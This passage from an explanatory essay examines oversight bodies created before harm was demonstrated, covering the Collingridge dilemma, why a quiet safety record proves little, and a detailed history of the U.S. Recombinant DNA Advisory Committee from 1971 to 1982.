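# Oversight bodies created before harm was demonstrated: what the precedents show

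## What counts as oversight before harm, and how to judge whether it worked

Anticipatory oversight is oversight of a technological risk that a government sets up before anyone has observed the feared harm. It usually starts when the government makes one body responsible for the risk, with or without the power to make binding rules. The United States has done this several times since the 1960s. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination planned the quarantine of the Apollo astronauts, in case they brought organisms back from the Moon. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee dealt with gene splicing, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity dealt with research that others could misuse to cause harm. For nanotechnology, the government set up an office to coordinate the agencies involved but did not create a separate regulator. Current interest in these precedents comes partly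 from the debate over who should oversee advanced artificial intelligence.

Scholars also use the word "oversight" more broadly. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) compared ten cases ranging from mobile-phone standards to fertility clinics, and it counts legislation, voluntary guidelines, public engagement and even measures to promote a technology as oversight. "Anticipatory governance" is looser still. *Anticipating Biopreservation Technologies that Pause Biological Time* quotes a definition of it as the effort to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". That includes foresight exercises and citizens' panels, where nobody in particular has to answer for the result. Designating a body makes it answerable for the result, so evaluators can ask afterwards what it achieved.

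### Four arrangements

People often call for "a body to oversee" a technology without deciding what it could order anyone to do. The phrase can describe at least four different arrangements.

An advisory committee is a group of outside experts that recommends action to an agency but cannot order it. Congress declared in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, that such committees should be "advisory only" and that the responsible official or agency should decide the matters before them. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report, counted 1,021 of these committees in the 2023 fiscal year, including 264 at the Department of Health and Human Services. The Act requires a balanced membership and, generally, open meetings and public records,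 so outsiders can see what advice an agency received. The agency decides how much weight to give that advice, but if officials routinely adopt it, the committee may in practice write the rules.

A coordinating body aligns the work of several agencies but has no authority over the technology. The main American example here is the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, which *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) describes as the lead unit of the federal nanotechnology programme. Such an office can bring agencies together and show them where their work overlaps, but if none of them has power over a given product, the office cannot give it to them.

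A funding condition binds only those who take government money, and they can lose that money if they break it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, uses one for gene splicing and related work. A section of its grants policy, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, applies NIH's safety guidelines to every project of this kind at an organization that receives NIH support for such research, including projects funded by others. The organization must keep a standing biosafety committee to review the experiments. If it fails to comply, NIH can suspend or end its awards, or require that NIH approve projects in advance. These penalties are heavy for a university but don't affect a company that takes no NIH money. The legal scholar Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, thinks this gap is smaller than it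 looks because public funders' decisions also carry moral weight with private researchers. Whether they do needs to be checked case by case.

A regulator is an agency that the law empowers to set and enforce binding rules. The same laboratory may also deal with one of these. Anyone who works with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must follow regulations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, whoever funds the work. NIH's *Public Health Security* summarizes the 2002 statute in this area, which targets accidental as well as terrorist misuse. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority had a more anticipatory origin. Parliament created it in a 1990 Act that also made clinics subject to licensing, responding to what Gunashekar and colleagues describe as public and parliamentary concern over the legal, social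 and ethical issues that fertility research raised.

These arrangements need different amounts of evidence. Bosso sorts governance tools by how early they act in the innovation process, and notes that binding regulation, which acts late, needs data strong enough to survive counter-arguments and legal challenge. Voluntary codes and partnership programmes need much less evidence, but firms can decline to join or can drop out. A government that wants to act early therefore tends to find the weaker tools easier to justify than the stronger ones.

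### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave this difficulty its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that once those consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow. *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Morozov, 2012) quotes a shorter version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

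Too little research only partly explains the lack of early knowledge, because many effects appear only when large numbers of people use a technology and arrange their lives and businesses around it. The same process produces what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the new one and firms, workers and customers gain an interest in keeping it as it is.

Governments have usually faced the late half of the dilemma, acting only after harm had appeared. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later, after further collisions, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency to replace a weaker agency and take charge of the nation's airspace. The response to slower harms has also come late. Parson gives the example of cars, which Americans put on the road by the million before anyone began to clean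 up the exhaust. Bosso sees a crisis as almost a precondition of change. The main American environmental statutes date from 1969 to 1976, and he expects no fundamental reform of them unless the public perceives a crisis.

Oversight that begins after harm can work fairly well. American aviation became very safe, and cars became much cleaner. But as Parson points out, this pattern counts as a success only where the early harm is limited and reversible enough to allow it. The basic case for anticipatory oversight is that the first accident might be irreversible or very large, and acting afterwards may then be too late.

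Scholars dispute how binding the dilemma is. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace it to assumptions about time, knowledge and the actors who hold power, and they doubt all of them. For instance, Collingridge never specified when "early" ends, and he pictured control as something that outsiders such as politicians apply to a technology, leaving out the researchers who shape it from within. Parson makes the more practical objection that a new machine often does harm by familiar means, such as a known pollutant, in which case regulators understand the risk well enough even if the machine is unfamiliar. Parson also finds that the conditions for knowledge and for control can differ sharply in scientific research. Very little may be known about an unprecedented experiment, but control may still be strong because public agencies fund much of the work and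 the researchers form a small community who know one another. That probably helps explain why so many of the American precedents concern publicly funded science or government missions, and few concern consumer products. The outlook is worse for loosely defined fields with many uses, and Parson includes nanotechnology and artificial intelligence among these.

In Genus and Stirling's account, Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that people can correct, rather than try to predict better. This meant keeping several technical options open and favouring choices whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to put right. Very large installations with long lead times and specialized infrastructure do badly by these criteria. He thought that entrenchment, competition between firms or nations, and the dogmatism of experts all hindered correction. Environmental lead is an example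 of the harm such dogmatism can do. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, so dominated the field that his findings fixed an erroneous limit for safe exposure. An advisory committee that draws its members from the field it oversees runs a similar risk. Liebert and Schmidt suspect, however, that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria quite literally might end up developing no new technologies.

### Three states of evidence

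"Before harm" can describe different situations. At one extreme, nobody has seen the feared event or anything similar enough to reason from. The Apollo planners were near this extreme, because no one had ever found life from another world. In other cases, a related source has already caused harm. Carbon nanotubes had no record of injuring people when officials began to worry about them, but asbestos did, and Bosso argues that experience with asbestos and silica was reason enough to limit exposure without waiting for proof. There may also be early signs of the harm itself, such as illness in laboratory animals or a small accident of the type people fear.

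The line between anticipated and demonstrated harm is not always clear. The magazine article *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported no documented injury attributable specifically to a nanomaterial, but growing evidence of unusual risks. Tiny particles reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot, and they react more readily because they have so much surface area for their mass. This evidence is stronger than an analogy with asbestos, but it does not demonstrate harm. How much action such evidence can justify also depends on who has the burden of proof. At the time, American chemicals law required the government to prove a risk, while in Europe the manufacturer had to show that a product was safe.

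People seem rarely to take precautions without some earlier harm to learn from. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked for examples because preparations for advanced AI may have to succeed without much feedback. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, scoring them on criteria such as how many years ahead people acted, how novel the threat was and how little feedback they had. None was clearly as prescient as the group's existing benchmark, the physicist Leó Szilárd, who scored 7.24 out of 10. The Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting at which biologists discussed the hazards of gene splicing, scored 5.70. The ratings are rough and, as AI Impacts acknowledges, subjective. Still, even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback could usually learn from earlier events,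 such as storms or other countries' wars.

The American cases differ in this respect, which limits what we can infer from them. If a body did well with the experience of asbestos to guide it, we can learn little from it about how to act without such a precedent.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Whether accidents happened is a poor test of anticipatory oversight, because the hazard may never have been real. Suppose, for example, that the hazard is real with probability 0.1. If it is real, an accident follows with probability 0.5 under a useless body and 0.1 under an effective one. If it is not real, no accident can happen under either.

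| | No hazard | Hazard, but no accident | Accident | Quiet record in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless body | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Effective body | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Years without an accident are thus almost as likely under the useless body as under the effective one. Someone who began with even odds on which was in place would, after such a period, put the chance of the effective one at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51 per cent. An accident would be much more informative because it is five times as likely under the useless body, and it would lower the same person's estimate from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent.

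Waiting longer barely helps. Suppose a real hazard is certain to cause an accident under the useless body and never does under the effective one. A quiet record then has a probability of 0.9 under the useless body and 1 under the effective one, which raises the observer's confidence that the body is effective to only 53 per cent. The Bayesian update is small because the hazard may not be real. If it were certainly real, the original accident rates would make the probability of a quiet record 0.5 under the useless body and 0.9 under the effective one, and the observer would move from 50 to 64 per cent. A good safety record therefore means more in aviation, where everyone knows that aircraft can crash and the industry tracks large numbers of minor failures, than in a field whose central danger is a conjecture.

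Parson reaches much the same view without the arithmetic. He writes that a low death toll does not show that people managed a risk well, especially when the feared event is improbable and catastrophic. He tentatively counts gene splicing as a success, but allows that the scientists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

### Five questions

If outcomes cannot show whether an oversight body worked, the evidence has to come largely from what the body did. *An Integrated Approach to Oversight Assessment for Emerging Technologies* (Kuzma, Paradise and colleagues, 2008) began with 66 criteria for judging oversight and reduced them to 28: seven on how an oversight system develops, fifteen on its attributes, five on its outcomes and one on how it changes. According to *Biotechnology executive order opens door for regulatory reform and social acceptance*, which applies the scheme to engineered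 microbes, a criterion was kept if more than 70 per cent of the experts rated it above 70 on a scale of 1 to 100. Twenty-eight criteria are hard to apply to historical cases with patchy records, but five simpler questions cover most of what matters for early designation.

An oversight body can be judged by whether people acted differently than they would have without it. A postponed experiment or a rebuilt laboratory is some evidence that they did, while a long run of meetings may not be. Parson suggests that when knowledge is poor enough, risk assessment may be largely a ceremony that lets people go ahead with a clearer conscience.

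One test is whether the oversight reached everyone who could cause the harm. Legal form matters most here, since a funding condition can cover every university and still leave out private companies. How serious the gap is depends on the hazard. Covering nine laboratories in ten removes most of a risk that grows with the number of laboratories, but it is much less reassuring if a single release could start an epidemic.

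Another test is whether the body learned and revised its rules. A body set up when little is known will make some of its first rules too strict or too loose. Parson therefore wants early controls that officials can tighten, loosen or redraw as they learn, and Gunashekar and colleagues list adaptability among the lessons from their ten cases. Loosening rules is not a sign of failure if new evidence justified it, but it may be if researchers had just grown tired of the old rules. Only one of Kuzma and colleagues' 28 criteria covers change over time, which is arguably too few, at least for bodies that start with so little knowledge.

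An assessment of an oversight body should count delay and abandoned research as well as money spent. If the hazard was never real, these losses brought no safety, but the body could still have been worth creating given the risk. In the example above, the effective body lowers the chance of an accident from 0.05 to 0.01, so it is worth having if an accident would do more than 25 times as much damage as these losses. A possible epidemic easily meets this condition, but a minor workplace injury may not.

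One test of an oversight body is whether it still worked when something went wrong. Sooner or later a seal leaks, a researcher ignores a rule, or precautions get in the way of an agency's deadline. These episodes are minor compared with the feared catastrophe, but they are often the only chance to see whether the body can maintain its authority over people with a strong reason to get around it.

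## Gene splicing, 1971 to 1982: the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and its first rules

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) explains the procedure. Researchers take DNA from two kinds of cell and cut it with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that leave ends able to join together. One piece is the vector, or carrier, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome). The vector carries the foreign piece into a host cell, whose descendants inherit copies.

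By 1976 biologists had moved genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and they expected the method to work with almost any gene from any organism. It gave them large quantities of a single gene to study, and they hoped that bacteria could make medically useful proteins such as insulin. But *E. coli* lives in the human intestine. A laboratory strain with a dangerous new gene might infect the people who handled it, or pass the gene to hardier bacteria. Nobody had seen either happen when NIH made an advisory committee responsible for the risk in 1974.

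### From a postponed experiment to the Asilomar conference

The first alarm concerned an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. He wanted to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus called SV40 and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* explains that this shocked some colleagues because SV40, though seemingly harmless in monkeys, causes tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in the test tube. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* part of the work, in the end indefinitely. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975, reconstructs these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

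Scientists had some evidence about the risk, because early polio vaccines had accidentally contained SV40 and the several million people who received them showed no obvious change in cancer rates. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists together at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss laboratory viruses. They found no case of a laboratory virus causing human cancer, but only a fuller study of the vaccine recipients could make this more certain.

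Meanwhile the technique was becoming easy. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), isolated a restriction enzyme whose cuts leave "sticky" ends. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon used it to join two plasmids and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist meeting. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a letter, which *Science* published that September.

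The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a single day in April 1974. Their conclusions, which appeared in July over eleven signatures, are usually called the Berg letter. It made four requests:

- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, and those that joined the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA.
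- They should "carefully weigh" any plan to link animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses.
- The director of NIH should set up an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards, develop ways of limiting them and write guidelines.
- An international meeting should discuss the problem early in 1975.

The letter had no legal force, but researchers did pause. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments already under way in his laboratory. His pledge is good evidence that the warning changed what researchers did. The pause held up little research, because it covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months.

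NIH chartered the committee, soon known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, on October 7, 1974, less than three months after the letter and before scientists had agreed on any rules. The committee was close to the people it would oversee, since ten of its twelve original members took part in the conference that supplied its first rules.

That conference, also at Asilomar, ran from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists could attend if they agreed to file nothing until the end. On the second day a working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, which later became a template for NIH's rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked which members of the group had experience with organisms that cause epidemics.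 The members sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments suggesting that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, made agreement easier by promoting an idea he called biological containment. In addition to using filters and sealed rooms, researchers could weaken the bacteria and vectors so that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described liability suits, and one remarked that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next day they approved a provisional statement, with four or five votes against. It allowed most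 work to resume under containment that matched its estimated hazard, but some experiments would have to wait.

The new committee adopted this statement as interim rules at its first meeting, probably on February 28, the date Fredrickson gives. NIH's *Review of Proposed Guidelines Concerning Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), a packet for a meeting of the director's advisers, gives February 26, but it also places the committee's meeting immediately after the conference, which ended on the 27th.

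### How the 1976 Guidelines worked

The committee spent most of 1975 writing permanent rules. Many scientists wrote in to complain about its July draft, most of them because they thought the rules too lax. A second subcommittee produced a stricter text, and in December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, calls this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He then held a public hearing, which the law did not require, and issued the Guidelines on June 23, 1976.

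The committee assigned each permitted type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, so that one barrier would still hold if the other failed (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*).

Physical containment had four levels. P1 required ordinary good practice in microbiology. Even this was a change for many laboratories, because many molecular biologists had little training with germs, and it had been common to handle viruses on open benches and draw up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged tube. P2 and P3 added equipment and facilities such as safety cabinets and, at P3, rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that air leaked inward. P4 required an isolated maximum-security laboratory, and few existed.

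Biological containment had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 strain with standard vectors. For EK2, researchers had to alter the bacterium or the vector genetically and show in laboratory tests that no more than one bacterium in 100 million would preserve the vector's genes outside special laboratory conditions. They might, for example, make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient it could not find in nature, or sensitive to bile salts in the gut. EK3 also required tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

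The strictest rules applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers break up an organism's entire DNA and insert the fragments without knowing which genes they contain.

| Source of the DNA in a shotgun experiment | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
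| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The committee ranked primates highest because their genes might function in people and their tissues might contain viruses that could infect people. The combinations it ranked lowest had presumably already occurred in nature.

The rules allowed researchers to use weaker containment once they knew more about the DNA they were cloning. A shotgun experiment with chicken DNA, for example, required a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. If the biologist first purified the gene until it made up at least 99 per cent of the DNA in the sample, and showed that no harmful genes were present, one of the two barriers could drop a step, giving either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A biologist who began with the shotgun method could continue under P2 with EK1 after isolating a colony of bacteria with the wanted fragment, describing it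 rigorously and finding it free of harmful genes.

The rules banned some experiments at any level of containment because a failure might do too much harm. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, make recombinants with genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, increase the virulence or host range of plant diseases, or give microbes new drug resistance that might undermine treatment. They also could not release any recombinant organism into the environment, or work with more than ten litres of a recombinant known to make a harmful product unless the committee granted an exception.

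The biologist with the chicken gene was primarily responsible for following these rules. He or she had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment in the grant application. A biohazard committee at the university inspected and certified the facilities, and the panels of scientists that reviewed grant applications for NIH checked the researcher's judgement. If they could not agree, the case went to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee or to a new NIH office that administered the rules.

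The scheme relied on a funding condition. NIH (1976) announced that the Guidelines applied immediately to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. An interagency committee then persuaded the other federal agencies that funded such research to adopt them. Private companies did not have to follow the Guidelines, but most industries chose to, according to Johnson's (1982) Congressional Research Service brief, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. This gap mattered less than it would today because federal money paid for most of the work. That later changed, and the committee's dealings with industry, field trials and gene therapy tested the limits of its authority much more.

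NIH conceded in its draft environmental statement that confidence in the Guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". These scientists believed that an organism was very unlikely to escape and would probably do no serious harm if it did. There was little experience against which to check either belief.

### Cambridge and San Francisco

The rules met organized resistance within weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) reported that a Harvard biologist thought many of the rules were unenforceable. Every level of containment called for insect and rodent control, but the biologist worked in a 50-year-old building full of red Egyptian ants that seemed impossible to eradicate.

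In July 1976 the Cambridge city council called for a three-month halt to research at P3 and above. The city then appointed a review board of residents who were not specialists in the field, and they heard both sides over several months. In January 1977 the board concluded that the research could proceed under NIH's rules with some additional safeguards, and the council made this local law the following month. Unlike NIH's rules, which were a condition of funding, the law applied to everyone in the city, including companies. NIH's leadership disliked the prospect of different rules in every town, and Fredrickson warned of "Balkanization". But the Cambridge board examined the problem in detail and reached a moderate conclusion, which counts against the assumption that laypeople would simply have banned the work.

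The breach at UCSF occurred while several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. Early in 1977 a UCSF team cloned rat insulin DNA with the plasmid pBR322. The experiment required an EK2 system, and the NIH director, who had to certify each such system individually, had not yet certified this one. The researchers later said that they had destroyed the clones when they realized the plasmid was not certified, and they repeated the work with one that was. Science reported the episode in September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned those involved in November.

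The danger was probably negligible. NIH certified pBR322 that summer, and it became one of the most widely used plasmids in biology. But the breach exposed a weakness in the system, which relied on researchers to monitor themselves and on local committees to notice if they didn't. The public learned of the violation from a journalist. NIH could still penalize violators because compliance was a condition of funding, and a researcher who attempted unauthorized gene therapy in 1980 lost some of his grant support.

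### The evidence on *E. coli* K-12 and polyoma

By early 1977 the committee had begun to think its rules were too strict, mainly because it had better information about K-12. Laboratories had grown the strain since the 1920s, and it had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in the human gut. Singer's summary already noted that K-12 does not normally settle in the bowel. It also reported that lambda, the bacterial virus most likely to serve as a vector, could not easily spread through the gut. In at least one test, people or animals that swallowed 100 billion lambda particles excreted no detectable lambda.

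In June 1977 NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease reviewed the old and new data with molecular biologists. They mainly considered whether a piece of foreign DNA could make K-12 cause an epidemic. To cause one, a bacterium has to colonize the gut, resist the body's defences, cause damage and spread to other people, and these abilities depend on many genes. In studies where animals and human volunteers swallowed K-12, the strain had not established itself. Attempts to make it dangerous by adding genes from disease-causing bacteria had also failed. The specialists agreed almost unanimously that K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen by accident.

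This result was strong but addressed a fairly narrow point. K-12 does not settle in the gut, but it survives passage through it and might still transfer a plasmid to a hardier resident bacterium. The Guidelines reduced this risk by requiring plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. For such a plasmid to move, the host must first pick up a second, mobile plasmid and then pass the original one to a third cell. Laboratory tests under conditions resembling nature usually detected no such transfers. Such a transfer was therefore very unlikely, but its consequences would still have depended on which gene the plasmid carried.

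Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH designed an experiment that tested the danger more directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice readily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents but apparently does not infect people. They put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Polyoma infections in the mice would show that bacteria could deliver a working animal virus. Mice are so sensitive to polyoma that the test should have detected even fairly inefficient transfer.

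To interpret the results, the team had to know how infectious the viral DNA was alone. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. The dose that infected half the animals was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. In the main tests, live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect mice by mouth or by injection. Bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end caused some infections when injected, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

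The experiment was reassuring, but it covered only one animal virus and a few vectors, so it could not show what a toxin or hormone gene would do in the gut. The few infections also meant that some constructions carried a very small risk.

The evidence was also slow to arrive, because precautions delayed the experiment meant to find out how much precaution was necessary. Under the Guidelines, cloning animal virus DNA in *E. coli* required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 systems existed, so the researchers needed one of the scarce P4 laboratories. In May 1977 opponents of the research sued to block the study, and NIH did not win the case until March 1978. The main papers appeared only in 1979, after NIH had issued its revised rules.

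### Congress retreats and the rules loosen

In 1977 it seemed quite likely that a regulator would replace the funding condition. Members of the 95th Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA. Some would have stopped all the research until a risk assessment was complete, and others would have licensed laboratories and researchers. The interagency committee advised that only a federal law could extend the Guidelines to everyone. Two bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required privately funded researchers to tell the government what they were doing, but Congress took no action on it.

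The scientists' lobbying was part of the reason. Fredrickson recalls that many had been indifferent until NIH invited their leaders to hear passages of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. By late 1977 some of those who had called for the pause were arguing that they had exaggerated the danger. Laboratories had by then done more than 250 investigations with recombinant molecules and seen no indication of harm, but that is too few to show much about rare accidents. The findings on K-12 were much stronger evidence, and they also weakened the case for a law.

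NIH still needed two years to revise the Guidelines. Fredrickson writes in his history that they "clearly needed revision" within six months of publication, and the committee started work in January 1977. But NIH had promised frequent updates in the original text without providing any procedure for making them, so each change was open to dispute over process. Opponents had also sued NIH under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, and NIH's parent department took a close interest in the new draft. The revised rules took effect on January 2, 1979, after two large hearings and 170 letters of comment.

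The new version exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and gave universities more of the responsibility. It also created a standing procedure for further changes. Each proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the committee met. The committee then discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided. Fourteen new members also joined the committee, including six who were not biologists.

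Under this procedure NIH loosened the rules quickly, in steps that Johnson's brief lists. In January 1980 it reduced the physical containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of all studies used, and let many researchers notify only their local committee. It made further reductions that November. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts altogether.

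The committee did not abolish its own rules. In April 1981 two members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. Baltimore had signed the Berg letter and helped organize Asilomar. After a special panel objected, the committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version by the panel's chair, Susan Gottesman. Her version kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and kept prior review for certain experiments. NIH published it in April. The committee loosened its rules after new evidence about the most common host, and kept some controls where there was less evidence.

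The excess caution did slow research. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by no more than two or three years. He blamed the lack of a procedure for revising the rules more than the strictness of the first ones. By early 1979 Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was complaining that the committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

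### Who set the agenda

Critics had been objecting to the scientists' control of the process since Asilomar. On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. Its signers, who included Jonathan Beckwith, the leader of the first team to isolate a gene, did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

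A related complaint is that the organizers defined the problem too narrowly. Charles Weiner, a historian of science quoted by GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic modification, wrote that Asilomar excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and dealt with "the means, not the ends". The committee later took a similarly narrow view of its job. In June 1982 it declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered them. This was a defensible reading of the treaty, but the decision left others to deal with misuse.

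In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at the same conference centre to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting and discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning, described competing accounts of the 1975 meeting. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others remember it as a needless disruption of good science, and a third group sees it as an elitist meeting that shut people out.

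*Taking responsibility*, an essay published in Science in 2025 and reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, belongs mainly with the third account. It argues that the real legacy of Asilomar was scientific self-regulation, and that this may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has produced "reactive distrust" in the long run. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) is more sympathetic to the participants. It treats responsibility at the 1975 meeting as a speech act, something the scientists took on by declaring it before witnesses.

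Defenders reply that the process worked and became more open than its critics acknowledge. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits the scientists with four decades of successful self-regulation and with unprecedented openness to other disciplines, the media and the public. Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but thinks these are minor details compared with the achievement. He adds that the committee met in public and published a large record of its work. Fredrickson's decision to hold a hearing in 1976 also supports the defenders' case, although he writes that many scientists resented it.

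The critics are right that having sixteen reporters present under an embargo in 1975 did not amount to public participation. The hardest conflicts came in the following two years, when towns and legislators confronted rules they had no part in making. The claim about lasting distrust is harder to support from this case. After the 1978 reforms brought outsiders onto the committee, the political fight over laboratory research largely subsided, which suggests that openness helped and could still help after a closed beginning.

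The committee's narrow membership also caused a problem that neither side emphasizes. Its insiders made rules that were too strict, at least for K-12, though one would expect them to go easy on their own field. They knew much more about genes than about how bacteria cause disease. Fredrickson wrote that, given another chance, they would surely have consulted experts on infections, who had a better sense of how unlikely an epidemic strain was. A broader committee might therefore have been more accurate as well as more legitimate.

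The original arrangement would probably be difficult to repeat. Imperiale, a scientist, told Michigan Public (2025) in an anniversary interview that so few people did this work in 1975 that a meeting could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide how science proceeds.

### Judging 1975 with hindsight

Fredrickson closes his 1991 essay by saying that Asilomar should be judged only on what was known at the time. He excludes both the enormous benefits of the research and the fact that none of the hypothetical hazards appeared in the following 15 years.

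A decision made under uncertainty should be judged by what was known at the time. Insuring a house is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. In 1974 biologists could cite a virus that caused tumours in animals and a host species that lives in people, and they had no reliable way to estimate the danger. Pausing a few types of experiment for several months was a small sacrifice, and the pause could easily be reversed. The same standard applies to those who defend the pause. Walters writes that the techniques entered the world's laboratories in an "ultimately innocuous way", but that outcome does not show that the scientists were right to be cautious.

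The pause is easier to defend under this rule than what came after. Anderson and his colleague presented some of the reassuring evidence on K-12 at Asilomar. The working group's report also considered how unlikely the strain was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson acknowledges that the debate moved too fast for participants to think this through. A critic can therefore fault the strict rules for ordinary K-12 experiments without relying on hindsight. The case for caution with tumour viruses was stronger, because the K-12 evidence had little bearing on them and the polyoma results were still years away. The rule offers no defence for the long delay in revising the Guidelines, because NIH recognized the need for revision at the time.

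Later experience is also evidence of whether the hazard was real, although the lack of accidents under strict containment cannot settle that. After July 1981, most recombinant DNA work could proceed without the federal containment rules, and a growing number of laboratories were doing it. If ordinary experiments with E. coli K-12 had posed a substantial danger, it should have become apparent in those years. The absence of accidents after the rules loosened is therefore much better evidence that these experiments were safe than the absence of accidents before. We can infer almost nothing from it about the experiments that the committee had prohibited, because few people had tried them.

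## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee after the first fears faded

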